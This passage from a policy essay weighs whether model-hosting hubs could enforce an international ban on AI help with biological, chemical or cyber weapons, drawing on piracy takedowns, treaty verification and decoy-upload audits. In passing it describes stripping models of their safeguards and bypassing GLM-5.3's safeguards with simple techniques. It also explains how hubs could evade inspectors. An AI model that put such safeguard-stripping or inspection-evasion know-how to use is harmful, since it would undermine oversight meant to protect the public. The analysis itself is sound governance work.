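Other studies are less encouraging. In *Catch Me If You Can*, Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert (2018) used German users' browsing records to study the 2011 closure of kino.to, the country's most popular pirate streaming site. In the next four weeks its users cut their piracy by about 30%, but their use of legal sites rose by only 2.5%. New pirate sites soon appeared and piracy recovered. The market was then split among more, smaller sites, which may have made it harder to police.

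*Baywatch* (Poort and colleagues, 2014) combined consumer surveys with monitoring of torrent users after Dutch courts ordered internet providers to block The Pirate Bay. It found that the blocks had no lasting effect on the share of people who downloaded illegally.

These results support removing models from many places at once and continuing to remove them, but they apply only partly to weapons. A film company gains if piracy falls by a fifth, even if millions of people carry on. Reducing the number of people with a stripped model by a fifth might prevent no attacks, or it might prevent the only one that would have happened. People who want a film can also buy it legally for a few pounds, while no legal service offers help with a nerve agent. And film pirates keep coming back for new releases, so there are many chances to deter them, whereas an attacker may need to download a model only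 once.

### The attempt to keep gun files offline

Gun designs are a closer comparison because one download can be enough to cause harm. In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a group in Texas, published plans for the Liberator, a single-shot pistol made mostly of 3D-printed plastic. Within days the US State Department, citing export rules, told the group to take the plans down. It complied, but by its own count people had already downloaded them about 100,000 times. Copies were soon on torrent sites.

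The group sued, partly on free-speech grounds, and in 2018 the government agreed to let it publish. The group put the files back online in late July, and a federal judge blocked the release a few days later. By then the files had been circulating for five years, so the policy had failed to make them unavailable.

Police recovered few printed guns in the years after 2013, even though anyone could find the plans. The campaign group Everytown for Gun Safety collected figures from about 20 American police departments and found that recoveries rose roughly tenfold between 2020 and 2024, to more than 300. By then, printers had become cheaper and hobbyists had published better designs with clearer instructions. Police may also have become better at recognising printed guns, so the true increase could be smaller.

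No controlled study seems to have tested whether the 2013 order reduced the number of guns people printed. The timing suggests that equipment, skill and the quality of the designs limited production more than access to the original files did. Biological and chemical weapons require far more equipment and skill than a plastic pistol, which is some reassurance about stripped models in general, but less about a model good enough to supply the missing skill.

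### Futility and friction

Critics who call removal futile usually argue that someone will always have a copy, and the evidence supports that point. Copies of LLaMA, the Liberator plans and thousands of Civitai models all survived removal, and people can now use an automatic program to strip a model's safeguards again. They may not need to do this for GLM-5.3, because Fasano and colleagues could usually get around the original model's safeguards with simple techniques.

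The case for removal is that even if a model still exists somewhere, getting it may take more time, effort and risk than most people will accept. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) argues that developers are responsible for creating harmful models, but that the platforms distributing them are mainly responsible for how accessible they are. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, made a similar point to Stokel-Walker. He accepts that determined criminals could themselves strip models of their safeguards, but sees a difference between that and offering the stripped models to everybody.

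10a Labs has some evidence that convenience matters for stripped language models. As installation became easier, the number of new applications built on them rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to 140–188 a month by late 2025. Ollama appears in the instructions of 43% of the applications, and direct downloads from Hugging Face in 14%. Models also improved during that period and more people learned to use them, so convenience is only part of the explanation. Still, if developers prefer the easiest source, many probably wouldn't search for a torrent.

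10a Labs also says that stripped models remain available despite removals. But it didn't recount the available copies after Triangle104, the large redistributor, disappeared from Hugging Face, so its data show that many models had copies elsewhere beforehand, but not how many became harder to get.

Removal almost never eliminates a model that many people have downloaded, but it often reduces how many people use it. Whether that reduction is worthwhile depends on who stops using the model.

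### Whom a weapons ban most needs to stop

Suppose 10,000 people look for the imaginary "Heron Uncensored". Of these, 9,950 are curious or want it for fiction, and 50 intend to use it for a serious attack. The hubs remove it. Nine in ten of the first group give up, but only one in ten of the second group does. The number of people who get the model falls from 10,000 to

995 + 45 = 1,040.

That is a drop of almost 90%, which the hubs could present as a great success even though the number of would-be attackers with the model has fallen only from 50 to 45. The percentages are invented, but real download figures would be misleading in the same way whenever casual users give up more easily than determined ones.

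Removal works best against casual users, such as teenagers experimenting with malware and angry people with no settled plan. Some of them could do real damage with a model that writes working attack code, so stopping them helps enforce a ban on AI assistance with cyberattacks. It helps less with biological or chemical weapons, because someone who won't spend an afternoon looking for a removed model is unlikely to spend months in a laboratory.

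Capable criminals have more reason to persist. A ransomware gang that expects to earn millions can afford a €10,000 computer and a few days of searching. It can also put up with an unreliable model. Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. If the attempts were independent, ten of them would succeed at least once with a probability of

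1 − 0.88¹⁰ ≈ 72%.

Removing a model from hosting hubs would delay a competent criminal gang, but not for long. The delay would be longer for a new model that few people have copied. Removal might also keep weaker criminals from catching up with the gang.

State-backed groups hardly need the hubs. They can keep their own copies of every important model, remove the safeguards themselves and run the models on government computers. The agreement is supposed to bind these groups if their government has signed it, but an order to Hugging Face won't restrain them if it hasn't.

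A ban on AI help with weapons of mass destruction probably most needs to stop small groups that have money, patience and some scientific training but lack something they need to succeed. The usual example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. It had chemists, laboratories and plenty of funds, and it made sarin, but its attempts to use anthrax and botulinum toxin failed. A capable model that answered every question might have helped with those failures. If hosting platforms had removed that model, an organisation that could build a chemical plant could still have found it on a torrent.

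Not every such group would be good with computers. A trained microbiologist may know nothing about AI models and take whatever is on the first site in a search. Asking around for something better could expose the plan, since police and informants may be watching the places where people trade removed models. The difficulty of finding a removed model could stop or reveal someone like this, but there is no good estimate of how many such people exist.

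Removal is most likely to have an effect before copies of a model spread, which takes longer when the files are large. Cui and colleagues conclude from the image models that platforms should concentrate on preventing publication, because deleting models afterwards achieves so little. A hub that couldn't prevent publication could at least avoid announcing a removal in advance. When Civitai gave notice, its users used the time to copy the models.

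## What platform enforcement could prove to other states

Duties on model hubs mostly stop people who don't try very hard, but a state could still use them as evidence that it is complying with an agreement. Another government can read a law and visit a public website, but it can't inspect millions of private computers. The amount of evidence it would expect depends partly on custom. Existing agreements on weapons of mass destruction already require states to control private individuals and companies, with weak checks on whether they do.

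### What existing agreements ask of states

Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention requires each party to take "any necessary measures" to stop people from making, acquiring or keeping biological weapons in its territory or anywhere else under its jurisdiction or control. *National Implementation of the Biological Weapons Convention*, a guide from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, explains that the necessary measures depend on each state's circumstances and legal system. An order for a hosting platform to remove a model that helps people grow anthrax would probably qualify. But another state could decide that criminal laws against making the weapon are enough, and nothing in Article IV clearly rules that out.

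The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has no inspectors. It also has no international organisation to implement it, only an Implementation Support Unit, which the parties decided in 2022 to enlarge from three staff to four, according to the unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling* (2025). Parties are supposed to exchange information every year on subjects such as laboratories, disease outbreaks and legislation. The record for a single year is 113 reports, and the convention has 189 parties. Shearer, Potter and colleagues, in *BWC Confidence-Building Measures*, note doubts about whether the reports are complete and accurate, and say they receive little analysis. A state that suspects another of a breach can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation.

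Governments are trying to improve this. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), written by an independent observer of the talks, reports that a working group had settled or nearly settled 93.5% of its draft report by August. The group had five working days left, in December, and Italy's ambassador warned that without agreement the whole process "risks imploding". Some of the text still under negotiation in August concerned only what later discussions of verification might cover. States negotiating an AI agreement could hardly count on borrowing a verification system from this treaty soon.

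The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter, and its inspectors visit chemical plants. Article VII requires each party to pass laws that prohibit individuals and companies from doing what the treaty forbids, and to set up a national authority to deal with the OPCW, which runs the treaty. But the OPCW learns about those laws mainly from the states themselves. The OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) records that 166 of 193 parties had reported such laws by July 2025, and 130 had laws covering all the basic measures, which include penalties and coverage of offences committed abroad. Of the 27 that hadn't reported any, only nine answered that year's request for an update. Some states reported less complete laws than they had in earlier years, perhaps partly because they kept poor records.

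*United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* (2004) requires every UN member to adopt and enforce laws against private actors who try to make or acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or who help others do so. States must also control "related materials". These include technology that people could use to design or produce the weapons, provided that a relevant treaty or arrangement covers it or a state has put it on a national control list.

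That definition lets a willing state act without a new treaty. The state could put a class of AI models on its control list and then argue that the resolution obliges it to control the hubs that distribute them. An unwilling state could leave models off its list, because the committee that oversees the resolution doesn't require any particular list, according to the United Nations' *Frequently Asked Questions on Resolution 1540 (2004)*.

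The 1540 Committee doesn't investigate or prosecute violations. It fills in a table for each state with information from governments and international organisations. An "X" in a box means that the committee thinks the state has taken the required steps or has cited a relevant law, not necessarily that it has met its obligation. The committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair* (2025) counts 185 states that have reported and eight that haven't. The committee and its experts visited four states that year, all by invitation, to help them write action plans.

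Officials are updating these tables for a full review of the resolution in 2027, according to UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026). The review would be a good time to ask states what they require of model hubs, although the committee's group of experts has vacancies to fill first.

UNODA also describes related work by the delivery company DHL, which its staff and the committee's experts met in March 2026. DHL screens shipments, customers and vendors, including against sanctions lists, and audits its own procedures. Like a carrier, a hub handles other people's goods and could refuse some of them, but it often knows little about who is downloading a file, whereas a carrier knows where it is sending each parcel. UNODA doesn't report how many suspect shipments DHL misses, so the example is better evidence that governments accept this kind of help than that the screening works.

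None of these agreements covers cyberattacks, so that half of an AI weapons-assistance ban would have even less to build on.

### The case for hub duties, premise by premise

The argument that states could meet such a ban through duties on hubs needs five things to be true:

1. Most people who download open-weight models get them through a few hubs.
2. States can give those hubs binding orders.
3. The hubs can find the models that the orders cover.
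4. Removing or gating those models makes it harder for would-be attackers to get them.
5. Other states can check that the hubs are doing this.

The first premise is well supported for ordinary downloads. The second would need new laws in most countries. The third holds for openly labelled stripped models, but much less for models with dangerous abilities. The fourth holds more for casual users than for organised groups.

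The fifth premise is independent of the other four, because whether a state can prove that it is carrying out a policy doesn't depend on whether the policy is useful. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) draw a similar distinction in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They ask how states could verify technical rules, but leave open which rules would reduce the danger.

Research on AI verification has mostly focused on much larger targets than a stripped model. Baker and colleagues consider projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, and exclude smaller activities partly to limit intrusion. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, discuss monitoring every copy of a model in use, which they consider difficult. Their most promising suggestion is to keep the weights inside a closely monitored data centre. That can't work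 once a developer has published the weights.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the more general difficulty that nobody has an instrument that measures whether an AI system will cause harm. Missile inspectors did have an instrument that met their needs. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, and inspectors could tell the two apart by measuring radiation because their warheads were different.

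Public hubs avoid part of this difficulty. Both governments can establish whether a particular file was available on a particular day, even though experts may disagree about whether the model is dangerous. Because anyone can download the model, both governments can also test it themselves, whereas no country lets its rivals take away a warhead to examine.

### What another government could check

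Another government can most easily check the law, by seeing whether it names an inspector, a deadline, a penalty and a method of detecting violations. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that only about half of the prohibitions on particular uses of AI were in binding law, and about half included a method of detecting violations. Passing a good law is roughly what earns a state an "X" in the 1540 committee's table. CBW Events observes that without effective implementation a treaty is "essentially just a declaration of intent", and the same is true of a domestic law that nobody applies.

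Removal logs give some evidence of implementation. A useful entry would include the file's fingerprint, who reported it, the dates of the report and the hub's action, and the grounds for that action. It would also show whether the hub or the uploader removed the file. Without such a log, people had to guess why Triangle104's hundreds of stripped copies disappeared from Hugging Face.

The hub writes the log itself, so other governments would need a way to check it. They could use a crawl, in which a program visits every public repository and records the files and their fingerprints. An independent researcher has already scanned every public model on Hugging Face, so a government could crawl the site every day and compare successive crawls with the log. The files that disappeared between crawls should be exactly those the log lists as removed.

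The crawls would also show how quickly the hub acts. Suppose a government reports 40 banned files on Monday morning and the hub's log lists them all as removed within six hours. If a crawl on Tuesday still finds three of them, the log is wrong. A daily crawl can time a removal only to within a day, so checking a shorter deadline would require crawling the reported pages more often.

A hub could deceive foreign inspectors by hiding banned files from visitors abroad while still offering them to domestic users. Hugging Face already lets authors block users in the European Union based on their apparent location. Inspectors would therefore need to connect from ordinary internet addresses inside the hub's country. They should also download a random sample of files and calculate the fingerprints themselves, in case the ones on the site are false.

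Shared lists of file fingerprints make the crawls more useful. If both governments have agreed that a file is banned, either can look for it on the other's hubs without running the model or arguing about what it does. A match is almost conclusive evidence that the file was there, but the lack of a match is weaker evidence that it wasn't, because an altered copy would have a different fingerprint.

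### Testing a hub with harmless uploads

Those checks mostly concern models somebody has already identified. To estimate how many the hub misses, inspectors would have to upload models it should catch and count how many get through. Airports test their screeners in a similar way with imitation weapons.

The test models must be harmless in case the hub fails to catch them. But if the rule bans models above some level of ability, a harmless model would fall below that level, and the hub would be right to leave it up. The governments could solve this by secretly agreeing to put a few weak models on the banned list. Inspectors would then upload altered versions of these decoys, with different names and formats, from different accounts. A hub that can recognise versions of a banned model should catch them.

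Suppose inspectors upload 60 such models, chosen at random from a large set, and the hub catches all 60. If its true miss rate is *p*, and each test is independent, the probability of this result is

(1 − *p*)⁶⁰.

A hub that missed 5% of such models would catch all 60 with probability 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046, or less than one time in twenty. A perfect score therefore supports the conclusion, with 95% confidence, that the true miss rate is below about 5%.

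| Test uploads | Caught | True miss rate is probably below |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15 | 18% |
| 60 | 60 | 5% |
| 60 | 59 | 8% |
| 300 | 300 | 1% |

An agreement should probably not demand a perfect score. A hub that missed only 3% of these models would catch all 60 just 16% of the time, so a fairly good hub would usually fail. Running more tests and allowing a few misses would be fairer. The governments would also have to fix the number of tests beforehand, since otherwise one could keep testing until it got the result it wanted.

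The more serious limitation is that the result covers only models like the ones in the test. Suppose half of the banned models people upload have revealing names and half are well disguised. The hub misses 1% of the first kind and 40% of the second, or about 20% overall. If all 60 test models have revealing names, the hub has a 55% chance of catching every one. If it does, the inspectors would report a miss rate below 5% when the true rate is about 20%.

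Including disguised models in the test would help, but it would leave fewer uploads of each kind. If the inspectors divided their 60 uploads equally among four kinds, catching all 15 of one kind would only show that the miss rate for that kind was probably below 18%. They would also have to guess which disguises people will use next year.

Decoys can't show whether a hub would recognise a dangerous new biology model that isn't on any list, because a realistic test would require uploading a dangerous model. Other governments would instead have to examine how the state's experts test powerful new models, and perhaps repeat some of the tests.

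Inspectors would have to keep the timing of the uploads secret from the hub and its government, because either could arrange extra vigilance while they took place. They would also need legal permission, because uploading something on a banned list might otherwise be an offence in the state they were inspecting.

### What the checks would miss

Crawls can't reach private repositories, which only the owner and chosen users can open. If uploaders moved banned models from public repositories to private ones, crawls would find fewer of them even though members of a closed group could still download them. The hub stores the private files, so it can still compare their fingerprints with the banned list. Inspectors could watch it do so, or put some of their decoys in private repositories. Businesses might accept fingerprint comparison because inspectors would learn about a company's private models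 only if one matched.

The parties can easily crawl a public hub in a state outside the agreement, but they cannot order it to remove anything. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that open-weight models often pass through several stages of modification and redistribution, often in different jurisdictions. A state could therefore pass every audit while its residents downloaded a banned model from abroad, and the other parties could complain only if the state had promised a result, such as keeping its residents from obtaining the model.

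An agreement would need to cover the registries behind local apps as well as the large hubs. If it named only Hugging Face, GitHub and ModelScope, inspectors would have no reason to look for the copies of models, stripped of their safeguards, that 10a Labs found on Ollama.

A government might also spare its own companies' models. American officials could decide that a Chinese model was too dangerous to leave open and that a similar American one was not, and Chinese officials could do the reverse. Crawls would expose obvious favouritism in removing banned models. If 95 of 100 banned versions of foreign models disappeared within two days, but only 60 of 100 versions of domestic ones did, the government would have to explain the difference. Favouritism in deciding which models to ban would be harder to expose. The best safeguard is for each side to test the other's models, which is possible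 as long as the weights are public or the testing side's experts can get access to them.

Hub audits are evidence about how a state controls private actors, much like the reports under Article VII. They do not cover what a government does with its own copies of a model. A state could use a model to design biological weapons in a military laboratory while its public hubs showed no violations.

The owner of a hub may have reasons to prefer that screening finds few banned models. Huang describes Nvidia as the largest contributor of open models and data to Hugging Face, with more than 500 models there. If its purchase of Hugging Face goes through, Nvidia will be responsible for screening a site that hosts its own models, and it also sells the chips on which people run other companies' models. Outright cheating would be risky for such a prominent company. A company in this position seems more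 likely to spend too little on looking for models it would rather not find, and test uploads are quite good at exposing that.

Hub employees would probably know about the cheating too. Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programmes and staff interviews among their six approaches to verification, and consider both relatively simple. These would be easier to set up for a hub than most of the other approaches, which rely on special equipment in or around AI chips. How well they worked would depend on how many people were involved in the cheating and how loyal those people were.

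Lists create a different danger, because a list of the models that experts consider most useful for building weapons would help anyone who wanted such a model. Even a list of fingerprints could help them, because people can look up a file by its fingerprint on any site that displays fingerprints. The decoys would waste only a little of their time. Cryptographic methods can let two parties find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest, which would limit what each hub learned.

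Giving the list to a rival government is riskier still, because the rival would learn which models the other side's experts had found most useful. The governments could send their lists only to the hubs, but then neither could use the other's list in its own crawls. As a compromise, they could share the fingerprints of models that are already widely available with each other and send those of the newest models only to the hubs.

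### One workable duty

A duty that another state could check would probably have to combine several measures. Suppose the United States and China agreed on the following duty and applied it to Heron, the imaginary open-weight model.

Before release, an official laboratory measures how much Heron would help someone build a biological or chemical weapon or carry out a cyberattack. The agreement sets a capability threshold for each subject. The thresholds are stricter for biology and chemistry than for hacking skills, which are more useful to defenders. Nearly all models would fall below these thresholds and stay open.

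Without a published method for setting the threshold, each government will accuse the other of choosing a convenient number. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) suggests a useful method, in which a release committee would list the kinds of people affected, estimate each group's chance of getting access with and without a restriction, and state what would make it reconsider. If attackers could already get an equivalent model elsewhere, the estimates would show that restricting Heron would mostly delay other people.

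Heron turns out to be above the biology threshold, so the hub offers it only to vetted users. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends letting only credentialed researchers download powerful models with clear scientific value. An approved body, not the model's author, would check each applicant's identity, institution and purpose. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* lists emergency access for people with credentials as an option for cloud providers. A hub would need something similar for security teams responding to an attack, who can't wait a week for an answer.

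Access could also vary by ability. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on biological tasks, proposes suppressing for all users the ability to evade the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Designing DNA fragments and operating laboratory robots could remain available in tiers. This is easier to arrange for a model hosted on a company's servers than for a downloaded one, because a vetted user who downloads the weights gets every ability in them at once. For downloads, the developer might have to prepare two versions of the model.

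A threshold and a gate would also cover specialised biology models, which a rule against stripping refusals would miss. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes that keeping these models safe has to depend mostly on outside controls.

The third part of the duty is a deadline for removing copies of Heron that appear outside the gate. The hub blocks exact copies at upload. When a government or a member of the public sends a precise report of an altered version, the hub suspends downloads within 24 hours and decides what to do within two weeks. Suspending the model first makes a mistake easier to correct than deleting it would.

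Uploaders can appeal to a panel whose experts are allowed to see the dangerous answers. The uploader receives the reasons but not the answers. The hub reports how many decisions the panel reverses. Other governments would also want this number, because a state that used the weapons rule to remove politically awkward models might have an unusual record of appeals, or none.

Finally, inspectors chosen by each side audit the other's hubs twice a year with crawls, samples from the removal log and test uploads. They can also test the gate by sending in applicants with false credentials. If the vetting body rejected all 60 applicants, the same arithmetic would apply, and so would the warning that more convincing forgeries might get through.

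Compared with gating or removal alone, the combined duty covers more cases, but it still can't undo a leak:

| | Gating alone | Removal alone | Combined duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron itself | Vetted users only | Open to everyone or deleted for everyone | Vetted users only |
| A stripped copy from a new account | Has no gate unless its uploader adds one | Comes down once someone finds it | Suspended as a version of a gated model |
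| A legitimate biologist | Applies and waits | Loses access if the hub deletes Heron | Applies and waits |
| What another state can test | Whether false applicants get in | Whether listed files have gone and decoys get through | Both, along with deadlines and appeals |
| Main weakness | One vetted user can leak the weights | Copies may spread first | A leak, and the cost of testing and vetting |

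Gating alone is appealingly simple, but it doesn't deal with stripped copies. Under removal alone, the hub must either leave a dangerous original open or take it away from everyone. The combined duty avoids that choice, but it requires a laboratory, a vetting body and an appeals panel in each country. Smaller states might have to share them.

The order of events matters more than the exact deadlines. If Heron's developer publishes the weights and the laboratory finds the danger a month later, the gate will only stop people who haven't already downloaded them. The duty on hubs would therefore have to come with a duty on developers to wait for the test before publishing. A leak by a vetted user would have a similar effect. A watermark in each user's copy might identify who leaked it, if the mark survived later changes, but the leaked weights would still be in circulation.

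### How hubs and open-weight advocates see it

No hub appears to have published a position on verifying a weapons ban. On openness more generally, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes Nvidia, Meta and Hugging Face as favoring open weights, and Anthropic and OpenAI as favoring closed models at the frontier. These positions match the companies' commercial interests fairly well. When regulators have asked for specific measures, hubs have tended to object that they weren't feasible, as Hugging Face did about filtering image tools across its whole site. The combined duty would require less than site-wide filtering, since the hub would compare files and act on reports without having to supervise what people do with a model.

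Gorwa and Veale are more hopeful, and think hubs could become "a careful, fair, and proportionate regulatory access point" if they put more resources into moderation. But they stress that a model is both content and a tool, which makes it harder to moderate than a post or a video. Under the combined duty, an official laboratory would make the hardest judgements, so hubs would not have to decide what counts as a dangerous tool.

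Open-weight advocates question whether the restriction is justified. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that limiting access may undermine the safety it is supposed to protect. It points out that people can also remove safeguards from closed models when the provider sells further training as a service. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* argues from the same evidence that removing safeguards is far cheaper when the weights are public, and that it cannot be reversed. The provider of a closed model can at least close the customer's account.

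The disagreement over hubs is narrower than it looks. *The Open-Weight Paradox* still gives platforms some legal responsibility for hosting "unattested deployments", which seems to mean running models without proof of what they are. That could cover a page where visitors try out a stripped model, though perhaps not a plain download. An advocate who accepts this responsibility might also accept a banned list of exact files, and object mainly to the threshold for original models.

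Advocates can also cite the US government's telecommunications agency, which concluded in 2024 that the evidence didn't yet justify restricting open weights but recommended building the capacity to monitor them and to act as they improved. Open-weight models have become much more capable since then, so the agency's assessment of the risk is out of date. But the capacity it recommended is much of what an audit system would need, and a state could start building it before any agreement exists.

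Some verification researchers would give hub duties a supporting role. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) includes prevention, though it isn't usually called verification, because it gives the other side more assurance that people are following the rules. The paper lists regulations and international norms on releasing model weights as part of a second line of defence. On this view, a government that audited another's hubs would learn how seriously the other was trying to limit the spread of dangerous models, but would still need intelligence agencies to look for copies that had spread anyway.
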